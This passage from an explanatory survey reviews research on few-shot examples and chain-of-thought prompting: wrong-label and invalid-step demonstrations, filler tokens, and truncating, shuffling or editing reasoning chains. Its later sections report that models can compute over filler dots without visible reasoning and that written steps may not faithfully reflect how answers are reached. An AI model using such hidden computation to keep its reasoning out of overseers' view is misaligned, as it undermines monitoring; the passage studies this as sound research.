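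The failure on new patterns may not carry over to large models, which have seen far more than five kinds of text and might combine them. A rival theory is that a transformer runs something like a learning algorithm on the examples during its forward pass. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Allan Raventós and others found that training on more varied tasks moves models away from choosing among known tasks and towards this kind of learning.

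### Examples with wrong answers

If examples teach a model its task, examples with wrong answers should teach it the wrong task. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by giving the examples random labels, so that a hostile film review might be labelled "positive". They used six models, from one with 774 million parameters up to GPT-3, and computed each model's answers in two ways. They used 26 datasets, covering tasks such as judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and answering multiple-choice questions.

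With 16 examples per prompt, replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Examples with random labels still led to much better results than no examples, so the examples must have helped in some way other than by providing correct answers.

Min and colleagues looked for that something by changing other features of the examples:

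- When random English words replaced the real labels, models that predicted the label directly usually lost 5 to 16 points.
- When unrelated sentences replaced the inputs, most of the models lost 3 to 16 points.
- When the examples no longer paired inputs with labels, the models did about as well as with no examples, or worse.

The models evidently used the examples to identify the allowed answers, the kind of text to expect and the format for a reply. They had already learned in training that hostile reviews are negative.

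Min and colleagues point out that whether the models learned a task depends on the definition of learning. They mostly did not if learning means picking up the rule that connects inputs to labels, but they did if it includes adapting to the labels and the format. The claim that a prompt changes the task is ambiguous in much the same way.

In one exception, random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, by nearly 14 points on a set of financial phrases. Random labels are also a mild test, because about half of them will be right by chance when there are two options. Min and colleagues acknowledge later work by Junyeob Kim and others in which systematically reversed labels substantially harmed performance. Qiu and colleagues cite findings by Jerry Wei and others that larger models can learn a new rule from altered labels. So the results hold best for smaller models and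 for tasks that the model can already do.

### Examples with invalid steps

Min and colleagues' examples had no written steps. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022, a different group from the one that proposed Plan-and-Solve) reports a similar test on worked examples. The researchers rewrote the working so that it no longer led logically to the answer, then gave the examples to text-davinci-002 with 800 GSM8K questions.

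In one example, Leah had 32 chocolates and her sister had 42. They ate 35, and the question is how many are left. The table shows how the working changed and the model's resulting accuracy on the test questions.

| Working in the examples | Leah's chocolates | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 15.4 |
| Valid | 32 + 42 = 74 in total, 74 − 35 = 39 left | 48.5 |
| Invalid, but about the question | Her sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more, 10 + 35 = 45, 45 − 6 = 39 left | 39.5 |
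| Right numbers, wrong subject | The same sums as in the valid version, but about the length of Patricia's hair | 32.8 |
| Right subject, wrong numbers | 19 + 31 = 50 chocolates, 50 − 29 = 21 left | 27.5 |
| Wrong subject and wrong numbers | Patricia's hair, with 19, 31 and 29 | 11.0 |

After seeing examples whose steps did not follow from the problem, such as 45 − 6 = 39, the model still wrote sensible solutions to the new questions. When its answer was right, its steps were almost always valid too. It could not have learned valid reasoning from these examples, so it must already have known how to solve such problems. This is the strongest early result in favour of task location.

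Wang and colleagues report that invalid examples preserve 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of valid ones. That figure is generous because it includes the accuracy the model reaches when the examples have no working. Valid working raised accuracy by 33.1 points and invalid working by 24.1, so the invalid examples kept about 73 per cent of the gain. The model got 196 questions right with only one of the two prompts, and for 62 of these it was the prompt with invalid examples.

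Irrelevant working reduced accuracy more than invalid working did. When both the subject and the numbers in the working were wrong, accuracy fell below the level for examples with no working. In 15 of the 20 solutions that Wang and colleagues read, the model had followed the examples by writing about something other than the question, often a stock subject such as cats and dogs or passengers and buses. In these cases the prompt did change which question the model was answering. Part of the drop in accuracy may have another cause, though, since the examples with wrong numbers also ended in wrong answers.

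The effects were much smaller in models with more relevant training. None of the changes significantly affected Flan-PaLM, which Google had trained on worked solutions to both kinds of problem in the study. Wang and colleagues also saw a drawback in this, because the model would still reason correctly if someone wanted invalid reasoning and provided examples of it.

These experiments altered the steps in the examples. Altering the steps a model writes for the question itself is a different test and can produce very different results.

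### A request for steps compared with worked examples

If worked examples mainly prompt the model to write steps, asking for steps should have much of the same effect. Kojima and colleagues compared the two methods on text-davinci-002, using Wei and colleagues' eight worked examples.

| Prompt | MultiArith (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
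| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Two worked examples | 84.8 | 41.3 |
| Eight worked examples | 93.0 | 48.7 |
| Eight worked examples, each with the phrase added | 92.8 | 51.5 |

On both tests, the phrase alone produced about four fifths of the gain from eight worked examples. It also helped far more than eight examples that gave only answers, so the steps mattered more than the examples.

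Worked examples still did 8 to 14 points better than the phrase. Some of that gap may come from showing the model when to stop. With the phrase, the model sometimes reached the right answer but kept writing and changed it to a wrong one, or restated the question without starting to solve it. With worked examples, it made different errors, often in calculations with three numbers, such as (3 + 2) × 4.

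Kojima and colleagues also put worked examples from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, in front of arithmetic problems. On MultiArith, the model got 27.0 per cent right with these examples, compared with 88.2 per cent with arithmetic examples in the same experiment. The mismatch did less harm on AQUA-RAT, an algebra test that is also multiple-choice. The model got 31.9 per cent right with the everyday examples, 39.0 per cent with suitable ones and 22.4 per cent with none.

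So an example has to contain steps and also resemble the question, at least in the form of its answer. "Let's think step by step" did better than the mismatched examples on both tests, probably because it prompts the model to write steps without suggesting their subject or the form of the answer.

### Newer models on mathematics problems

The models in these studies date from 2022 or earlier. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on newer open models, including Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion, two Gemma 2 models and Ministral-8B. It used all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K and 5,000 competition problems from MATH.

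In every prompt, Cheng and colleagues told the model to reason step by step and to put its final answer in a box. They therefore measured what examples add to a request for steps rather than to a bare question.

They found that common evaluation software had marked many correct answers as wrong. On GSM8K, the software took the last number in the response as the answer, although the prompt had told the model to put the answer in a box. If a model put 45 in the box and then mentioned 72 seats, the software recorded 72 as the answer. Worked examples reduced the problem because they ended with "So the answer is" and a number, and the models copied this ending. Few-shot prompts therefore scored higher even when the reasoning was no better.

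When Cheng and colleagues read the answer from the box instead, scores without examples rose substantially and passed all the few-shot scores. This comparison favoured the prompts without examples, because the researchers had corrected only those scores. They then corrected the scores for every prompt and tested seven ways of choosing eight examples, such as taking those with the longest solutions or those most similar to the question. In most cases the stronger models did at least as well without examples. The few gains from adding examples on GSM8K were around 0.2 points, or about three problems.

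Cheng and colleagues replaced parts of the examples with "xxx" to find out which parts had helped under the old scoring. Accuracy fell when they masked the question and fell further when they also masked the working. When they masked the closing phrase too, accuracy returned to the level for no examples. Since the old scoring penalised answers in the wrong format, this mainly shows that complete examples convey the format better.

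In another test, researchers replaced half or all of the words in the examples with "XXX", or shuffled the words into a random order. They did this with ordinary examples and with solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. The three Qwen2.5 models tested, with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, lost little accuracy in most cases, and the largest sometimes did slightly better with half of the words replaced. Intact solutions from the stronger models usually led to higher accuracy than ordinary examples, but rarely to higher accuracy than no examples.

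Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples, citing attention maps in which Qwen2.5-7B gives the examples little weight as it writes. But another of their results suggests that examples do affect what a model writes. Llama 3.1 8B made almost the same number of errors on GSM8K with eight examples as with none, but it got only 91 problems wrong in both cases. It got another 92 wrong only without examples and 91 wrong only with them. Adding the examples therefore changed the outcome on 183 problems, or 14 per cent of the test, so equal accuracy doesn't prove that a model ignored them. This result doesn't show that the model learned from the examples, because any change to the prompt might have had a similar effect.

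Even with the corrected scoring, worked examples significantly improved accuracy for three weaker models, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and the older Llama 2 7B and Qwen-7B. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did best without examples. Size is not the only factor, since Qwen2.5 needed examples less than the older 7-billion-parameter models did. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models were trained on many worked solutions and no longer need them in the prompt.

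That explanation fits task location well for the strong models, because the request for steps has already identified the task. The weaker models' results are harder to interpret. The examples may have supplied a method that these models lacked, as Cheng and colleagues believe. Or the models may have had the method but been less likely to use it when given only an instruction. Testing them with examples that contain invalid steps, as Wang and colleagues did, could help decide between these explanations.

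### Reasoning models

Reasoning models have even less need for examples of reasoning in the prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's developers first collected thousands of examples of a conversational thinking process, then improved the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. R1 therefore already has its own style of reasoning before it is prompted.

Worked examples in the prompt may interfere with that style. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) advises users to avoid few-shot prompts with R1 because such prompts have been shown to make the model worse at complex tasks. Ariel and colleagues found a related effect in ordinary models, which wrote out less of their working after seeing examples that gave only answers.

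But examples do not always hurt R1. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model sorted Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment, and its accuracy rose from 76.77 per cent without examples to 91.29 per cent with 30. This task depends less on long reasoning than on knowing where one level ends and the next begins. A review that calls a kettle "good, but a bit slow" could reasonably go into either of two levels. Examples can show which one the dataset uses, which the model cannot work out by reasoning about the review.

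### Questions with unfamiliar conventions

*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested seven models on calculations with dates and times, which can break the rules of ordinary arithmetic. For example, when the clocks go forward in spring, one minute after 1:59 a.m. may be 3:00 a.m. Its benchmark also has its own conventions for answers. If a time occurs twice because the clocks went back, the model may have to give both possibilities, separated by two vertical bars. If the time never occurs, it may have to write "ABSTAIN".

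One part of the benchmark has 500 realistic questions that GPT-5 Pro drafted and people checked. The researchers first gave the models a minimal instruction, then a statement of the conventions, and then the same statement with two, four or eight examples of the same question type. The examples included answers but no working. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for five of the models.

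| Model | Minimal instruction | Conventions stated | Conventions and two examples | Conventions and eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.0 | 30.2 | 36.8 | 41.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2 | 13.2 | 41.0 | 51.8 |
| Phi-4 | 28.0 | 45.0 | 42.2 | 46.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 57.8 | 63.0 | 71.2 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 73.2 | 73.0 | 76.6 | 67.8 |

Gemma's accuracy rose by 29.4 points, 18.2 from stating the conventions and 11.2 from the examples. Adding eight examples to the written conventions raised Phi-4's accuracy by only 1.4 points. Qwen gained little from the written conventions but 38.6 points from the examples.

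Some of Qwen's gain came from following the format more often. With the conventions stated but no examples, 64.2 per cent of its answers were in a permitted form, and eight examples raised that to 93.8 per cent. Among the answers in a permitted form, the share that were correct also rose, from about 21 per cent to about 55 per cent. Gemma's answers were all in a permitted form without examples, so better adherence to those forms can't explain the last 11.2 points of its gain.

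The experiment still does not prove that the examples taught the models how time works. An answer can have a permitted form but not the one the question requires, such as a single time where the benchmark expects two. The examples matched the type of question, so they could have shown the models which form to use. The experiment cannot separate this effect from better arithmetic.

The apparent drop in accuracy for GPT-5-nano and Gemini with eight examples is probably not real. The researchers had responses to only 412 of the 500 questions for that prompt, and they counted the missing ones as wrong. GPT-5-nano's score of 67.8 per cent means 339 correct answers, which is 82 per cent of 412. With two examples, it correctly answered 80 per cent of the 478 questions that had responses. If the missing questions were not unusually hard, the extra examples did not reduce accuracy.

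### Correct examples that make answers worse

Qiu and colleagues found that making a prompt's examples correct and relevant may not be enough to improve it. They edited short film reviews to change the sentiment from positive to negative, for instance by writing that one "can't say" a film is wonderful. They changed the labels to match, so every example was still correct. Each prompt had 32 examples and an explicit instruction to judge the sentiment.

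When all the examples were edited this way, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 96.4 to 56.9 per cent, not far above guessing, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 98.2 to 66.0 per cent. The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models hardly changed. Replacing examples with neutral facts, such as that the sun rises in the east, reduced accuracy only mildly, so the smaller models' errors were not simply a failure to identify the task.

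Qiu and colleagues think the models inferred too much from the edited examples. If favourable words keep appearing with the label "negative", a model may treat them as evidence for that label. In terms of the Bayesian formula, the examples fit the intended task, but they also fit a different one that gives wrong answers on ordinary reviews. A similar bias can come from a single example. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, gave small models one example and asked them whether one sentence follows from another. That example's label significantly affected most models' accuracy.

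Qiu and colleagues also tested logic problems, and some of their results limit how far one can extend Cheng's findings. Qwen2.5-72B, which gained almost nothing from examples in mathematics, rose from 59.3 to 75.2 per cent on hard logic problems when it received eight ordinary examples with worked reasoning, and Llama-3.1-70B rose from 58.3 to 75.0 per cent. Some of this gain may come from writing out steps rather than from having examples. The newer Gemma-4-31B did not improve, scoring 87.3 per cent without examples and 85.9 per cent with them.

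Adding distracting facts to all eight examples and shuffling their premises reduced the benefit. Qwen2.5-72B still reached 71.5 per cent, well above its score without examples. Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 57.8 to 51.9 per cent, slightly below its 53.0 per cent without examples.

### What an example can specify

Current models seldom need an example to write out steps for school and competition mathematics, since they usually do so unasked or after a short instruction. The older experiments support this, since even invalid examples led text-davinci-002 to write valid solutions. As the logic results show, it is less clear whether examples are needed outside mathematics, and weak models may get part of their method from the prompt.

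An example can also supply information that the question lacks. Suppose a railway company reserves one seat in each carriage for staff and never counts it as free. The problem about free seats on a train with 4 carriages doesn't mention this, so the natural answer is 45. Now suppose the prompt begins with a solved problem about a train with 3 carriages of 10 seats and 12 passengers, where the answer given is 15 instead of 18. If the model is supposed to follow the same convention, the correct answer to the original problem becomes 41.

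This literally changes the task, because the same words now have a different correct answer. "Let's think step by step" cannot have this effect, since it contains no information about seats. The usual worked examples for GSM8K don't have it either, because they follow the same ordinary arithmetic as the test questions. Researchers who say that examples are unnecessary are generally referring to problems like those in GSM8K.

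Worked steps can make such an example much more useful. The answer 15 alone is equally consistent with the company reserving one seat per carriage, which gives 41 for the longer train, and with it reserving three seats on every train, which gives 42. Including the step "3 carriages have 3 staff seats" leaves only the first reading. A plain sentence in the prompt, such as "One seat in each carriage is for staff", would work just as well.

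## Experiments that alter or erase the written steps

A gain in accuracy shows that written steps help, but not why. The model may need their content, such as a subtotal from which it then subtracts, or only the extra computation that comes with any additional token. The form of the steps might also help, because text laid out like a worked solution may tend to end in a right answer. In that case, even faulty steps would improve accuracy.

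Researchers test these explanations by editing the steps and checking what happens to the answer. In the problem about free train seats, the model writes 4 × 18 = 72 and then 72 − 27 = 45. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Edit | If content matters | If extra computation matters | If form matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the steps | Gain disappears | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |
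| Replace them with equally many dots | Gain disappears | Gain remains | Gain disappears |
| Change 72 to 82 and let the model continue | Answer becomes 55 | Answer stays 45 | Answer stays 45 |
| Shuffle all the words and numbers | Gain mostly disappears | Gain remains | Gain disappears |

Deleting the written steps is a poor test by itself, because all the explanations predict the same result. Early studies also often edited the worked examples in the prompt rather than the steps the model wrote.

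### Changing one element of the examples

In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) used what they call counterfactual prompts, each of which changes one element of an ordinary few-shot prompt. In one of their examples, Shawn has five toys and gets two more from each parent. The table shows how PaLM 62B, a smaller version of Google's PaLM, did on GSM8K.

| Working in the examples | Problems solved (%) |
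|---|---|
| None | 10.1 |
| Ordinary sentences and equations | 27.4 |
| Greek letters instead of numbers | 25.7 |
| Wrong equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7 | 24.4 |
| Odd word order ("With 5 toys, Shawn started") | 23.2 |
| Sentences without equations | 21.5 |
| People and objects that do not match the question | 16.6 |
| Equations without sentences | 10.0 |

When the worked examples in a prompt contained wrong equations, the model still got about five sixths of the gain from step-by-step prompting. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh concluded that the steps mainly show the model what to put in its output and may do little to teach it how to solve the problem. Other researchers reached a similar view after testing worked examples with invalid reasoning.

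The claim fits the arithmetic results better than it fits some of the other results. One test asked the model whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and the steps in the prompt's examples stated that a player and an activity belonged to the same sport. When the examples matched players with the wrong sports, accuracy fell from 93.7 to 46.0 per cent, below the 71.1 per cent for examples without steps. The pattern in these steps is also the rule for answering the question, so a wrong pattern misleads the model.

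Prompts with bare equations fail, which suggests that the sentences the model writes help it reach the answer. One problem says that a crocodile grows 8 inches in 4 years and asks how much it will grow in 13 years. After ordinary examples, the model wrote that the crocodile grows 2 inches a year and reached 26, but after examples with only equations, it wrote 8 × 13 = 104.

### Cutting a chain short and inserting mistakes

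In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited chains of reasoning written by a model with 175 billion parameters. They collected 100 chains for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. In one experiment, they cut each chain after every sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. In another, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version, let the model continue from there, and then asked for the answer.

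In one question, 30 per cent of a population own a television, and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The model had correctly worked out that 7.2 per cent of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the written steps, the model calculated 6 per cent, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67 per cent. The content explanation predicts this kind of change in the answer.

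The next table covers five of the tests. Its last two columns give the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the chain or inserted a mistake.

| Test | Gain from steps (points) | Changed by cutting (%) | Changed by a mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQUA-RAT (algebra) | 15.3 | 44 | 52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 1.0 | 26 | 31 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 3.8 | 12 | 21 |
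| HellaSwag (completing a text) | −4.7 | 12 | 23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.8 | 2 | 7 |

On algebra, the model's answers depended heavily on the steps it had written. On easy science questions, it gave the same answer almost regardless of the steps, probably because it could already answer 96 per cent of the questions without them. On LogiQA, the steps often changed the answer, but about as often for the worse as for the better.

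If the answer stays the same after a mistake is inserted into the written steps, the result is harder to interpret. The model may not have used the steps, or it may have corrected the mistake in later steps.

Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the gains from written reasoning came from its exact wording or from the extra tokens. They had a model reword the beginning of each chain without seeing the question, and accuracy hardly changed, so the exact wording was not important. They also replaced each chain with dots, up to the length of the longest chain for that question. Accuracy did not rise on any test and fell slightly on some, so extra tokens alone did not help this model.

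### A cipher that separates three influences

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested models on a single task, decoding shift ciphers. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "stay" into "fgnl". The models had to decode seven-letter strings, some common words and some nonsense, with every shift from 1 to 25. Without written steps, GPT-4 got nothing right at most shifts. When the prompt showed it how to decode one letter per line, its average accuracy was 32 per cent.

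Three things influenced that accuracy:

- **Probability.** At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70 per cent of the common words and 26 per cent of the nonsense strings.
- **Memorization.** Accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, which internet forums use to hide spoilers and which is therefore common in training text.
- **Noisy reasoning.** Apart from that jump, accuracy fell as the shift grew towards the middle of the range and recovered near 25. Moving 25 places back is the same as moving one place forward, so the error rate followed the number of places the model had to count.

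GPT-4's final answers often did not match its written steps. With common words at a shift of 13, it decoded every letter correctly in only 16 of 100 cases but gave the right word in 70. If the steps give S, T, A, Z, the model may still answer "STAY". This tendency caused errors when the right answer was nonsense. At a shift of 4, GPT-4 correctly decoded all the letters of 21 nonsense strings, then gave a wrong answer for 14 of them.

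Prabhakar and colleagues tested whether the letters mattered by telling GPT-4 to keep the same line-by-line layout and think about each letter, but write an asterisk in its place. Accuracy dropped to about the level without steps. The layout and the additional tokens were still there, so neither form nor extra computation can explain the gain from written steps. Even partly wrong letters were useful, because they narrowed down the possible words.

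Each letter of a shift cipher can be decoded independently, so in principle a model could decode all seven letters at once while it wrote the asterisks. GPT-4's failure shows only that it had not learned to use the asterisks this way.

### What filler tokens can add

Unlike written steps, filler tokens such as asterisks don't carry a result back to the first layer. The model can still compute at a filler token's position, and attention can pass the result to later positions, but only in a higher layer. Filler therefore adds width to the computation but no depth, as He and colleagues put it.

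Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, found a problem that a model can solve with parallel computation across filler dots. The input is a list of short numbers, such as 01, 10, 73 and 27, and the question is whether any three of them sum to zero, adding each digit separately and ignoring carries. In this list, 10, 73 and 27 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0. At each dot, the model can add one pair of numbers and, in the next layer, check for a third that completes the pair, without using results from other dots. At the final position, it checks whether there was a match at any dot.

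Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on such lists. On lists of 12 numbers, the model was always right when it had dots before the answer. A model trained without dots reached 66 per cent, close to guessing, even though it made five times as many passes through the training data.

Training models to use the dots was difficult. Half of the successful model's training examples had the sums of all the pairs written out in place of the dots. Models whose training examples all used dots did no better than models without dots. Training on chains in which each step depended on earlier results, as in most human explanations, did not generally help either. Dots cannot replace such a chain, because the computation at a later dot would need the finished result from an earlier one.

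Ordinary language models seemed unable to benefit from filler tokens at the time. In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, a 2023 study at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Kshitij Sachan found that they did not help GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2, which is consistent with Lanham's result.

### Newer models that benefit from filler

That has changed. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave about 20 models 907 fairly easy competition problems and required an immediate answer. The models saw each problem once, five times, or once followed by the numbers from 1 to 300. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

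| Model | Problem once | Problem five times | Problem and counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.5 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 19.1 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 31.0 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6 | 35.8 | 32.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 42.3 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.9 | 46.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 51.0 |

Dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well as counting for Opus 4.5. Gains were larger on generated arithmetic, where counting to 100 raised its accuracy from 46.8 to 58.7 per cent. Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model to benefit measurably, from repeated problems. Filler can also lower accuracy. On the same arithmetic, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 53.2 per cent without filler, 31.8 per cent with counting and 68.3 per cent with the problem repeated.

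A reader of the post asked whether the prompt had simply encouraged the model to do better by announcing that filler would give it extra space to process the problem. Greenblatt tested this on Opus 4.5. Accuracy was 45.8 per cent with the announcement but no filler numbers, practically the same as the no-filler baseline, and 50.4 per cent with the numbers but no announcement. The gain therefore came from the extra tokens rather than the wording. Comparing "Let's think step by step" with a direct answer can't separate these two effects.

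Repeating the problem may help partly because a model processes each word without access to the words that come after it. When the model processes the first sentence of the second copy, it can use the whole question from the first.

Filler improves accuracy, but much less than written reasoning does. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6 per cent of the competition problems when it could reason at length, and filler closed only about an eighth of the gap between that score and its score when answering immediately.

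Two studies from 2026 extended these results. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic and on multiplying four-digit numbers. Counting to 100 raised the accuracy of Opus 4.5 by 11.2 points on arithmetic and 10.0 on multiplication. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication and nothing on arithmetic, and Qwen3-235B gained on neither. GPT-5.5 already scored above 98 per cent on both, so it had little room to improve. The largest gain, 30.0 points for Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is less certain. The model's developer does not let users write the beginning of its reply, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that this may have affected which responses they could compare.

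Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found larger effects when models solved small systems of equations. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31.1 to 61.0 per cent and Kimi K2's from 18.4 to 36.4 per cent. These problems have a few steps that depend on each other, so filler can help with serial problems as long as the dependent steps fit within the model's layers.

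Brauer and colleagues also looked at what the models computed at the filler positions. One type of question asks for the sum of two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The researchers translated the internal values at each position into the token they most resembled. The first number was clearest at the early dots, the second appeared later, and the sum appeared just before the answer. When a model answered incorrectly, the two numbers were usually present in the internal values but the sum was missing.

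To check that the answer depended on these values, the researchers asked the model to add a given number to a single fact, and copied the results stored at the dots in one question into another. In 13 per cent of cases, the model then gave exactly the answer that the copied values implied. More often, the copying only made that answer more likely. On the equations with the dots, the intermediate results appeared in the same order through the layers as when the model answered at once, but were spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each result appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler therefore seems to extend the ordinary single pass rather than replace a written derivation.

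Brauer and colleagues found no gain when the filler came before the question, as expected if the model uses the dots to process the question. But some of the benefit may have another source. In one case, multiplication without examples on Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues found that filler still helped after they blocked it from attending to the question. They suggest that the extra tokens may shift attention or positions in a helpful way. Filler can also change the kind of reply. When it consisted of lists of animals or colours, Qwen3.5-397B wrote long text instead of a short answer, and its accuracy on multiplication fell almost to zero.

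### Erasing and shuffling long chains

Reasoning models write much longer chains than the models in the early experiments. He et al. edited the finished chains of four reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and three versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and then made each model answer immediately. The problems came from MATH-500 and two years of AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition.

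Replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 points on MATH-500. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on one year of AIME and 69 on the other. The models still solved 13 to 33 per cent of the MATH-500 problems, with the largest model doing best. Other replacements that did not depend on the chain's content had similar effects. For these models and problems, the extra token positions did not make up for the missing text.

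Shuffling the sentences in the reasoning chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain did. With the tokens shuffled, Qwen3-32B answered no AIME problems correctly.

Shuffling the sentences probably did no harm because the model had already finished its reasoning, and a finished chain usually contains a sentence that states the answer. The model only had to find that sentence, so the result doesn't show that the order of reasoning is unimportant. Cutting the chains short supports this explanation. The next table gives Qwen3-32B's results on the 2024 AIME.

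| Share of the chain kept (%) | Correct answers (%) | Shortened chains that already state the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 13.3 | 15.8 |
| 50 | 33.3 | 38.3 |
| 75 | 60.0 | 68.3 |

The two right-hand columns rise together, so the model seldom completed a solution by itself once it had to stop writing. It did the work as it wrote, when each step could draw on the ones before it. Shuffling the steps afterward cannot test whether their order mattered during the writing.

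He and colleagues say that shuffling tokens does damage because putting them back in order is serial work, which a single pass cannot do. The damage could also have other causes. Scrambling the train solution into "27 = 18 45 − 4 72" keeps all the numbers, but nothing marks 45 as the answer. The models had also never learned to read such text.

The same caution applies to another of their tests, which described the A5 rearrangement problem to Qwen3 models in words, as an object that turns through a series of rotations and ends in one of 60 orientations. After four rotations, Qwen3-32B named the right orientation 62 per cent of the time with its full chain, while no model exceeded 3 per cent with filler. This fits their theorem that filler cannot replace the steps on long lists of this kind. But four rotations is a very short list, and the models did equally badly with filler on two related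 problems that a shallow circuit can solve, so what they had learned probably limited them here well before their depth did.

### Steps that seem to do nothing

If erasing the whole chain is so harmful, one might expect most of its steps to matter. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, a paper they have since revised to include newer models, argue that many are "decorative". To score a step, they stop the model right after it, ask for the final result, and measure the probability of the answer that the full chain led to. Then they slightly change the numbers in the step and measure again. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed as well:

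score = ½ · (|difference with earlier steps intact| + |difference with earlier steps changed|)

Suppose the model ends the train solution with a check, 45 + 27 = 72. With the earlier steps intact, changing the check might lower the probability of 45 from 0.98 to 0.96. With the earlier steps changed, the check might be the only correct step left, and changing it might lower the probability from 0.30 to 0.10. The score averages the two drops: ½ × (0.02 + 0.20) = 0.11. The second comparison is meant to detect steps that seem unnecessary only because an earlier step gives the same information.

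Zhao and colleagues count a step as decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On the MATH problems, nearly 60 per cent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative by this definition, as were about 35 per cent of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30 per cent of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Many of these steps were calculations, and some were checks of earlier work.

The score probably overstates how many steps have no effect on the final answer. It measures a step's effect on an answer given immediately after it, and early in a hard problem the model may be unable to give the right answer whether or not the step is correct. A step that supplies a number needed ten lines later would then score close to zero. Later steps scored higher on average, as would be expected if this is right.

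Zhao and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from finished chains. Accuracy changed little, but removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. This test has the same weakness as the sentence shuffle, because the remaining half may include the sentence that states the answer.

Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 chains with the lowest-scoring half of the steps removed. Its chains on new MATH problems then averaged 488 tokens instead of 732, and its accuracy was still 88 per cent. The paper reports a 66 per cent reduction in length, but the token counts show a reduction of one third. The model produced these shorter chains from the question alone, so at least a third of what it used to write was unnecessary.

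### How a needed chain can contain idle steps

A chain can be necessary even if no single line in it is. Suppose a model writes "72 seats" in three places. Changing one of them may not change the answer of 45, because the other two still give the right number. Deleting all three removes information that the model may not be able to recover in one pass. Zhao's experiments mostly make the first kind of change and He's make the second, so their results don't conflict.

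The filler results also depend on the problem and the model. Asterisks did not improve GPT-4's performance on a task whose parts it could have handled in parallel, while newer models do benefit from filler on arithmetic. Neither result carries over to a problem with hundreds of dependent steps, because filler characters cannot record the result of one step for use in the next.

The format of a model's own steps is the least supported explanation for their effect. PaLM still wrote useful solutions when the examples contained wrong equations, so the examples worked partly by showing a format. But GPT-4 lost the gain in the asterisk test even though it kept the format, and the mistakes Lanham inserted often changed the answer. When a model writes its own solution to a problem it can't answer immediately, the numbers and words in the steps matter more than their layout.

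### Relying on the steps and reporting the reasons

These experiments measure whether the answer depends on the steps. That is separate from whether the steps truthfully report how the model reached its answer, although researchers often discuss both under the name "faithfulness". Lanham and colleagues use the word for reasoning that accurately represents the process behind the answer, and they acknowledge that they had no independent way to observe it.

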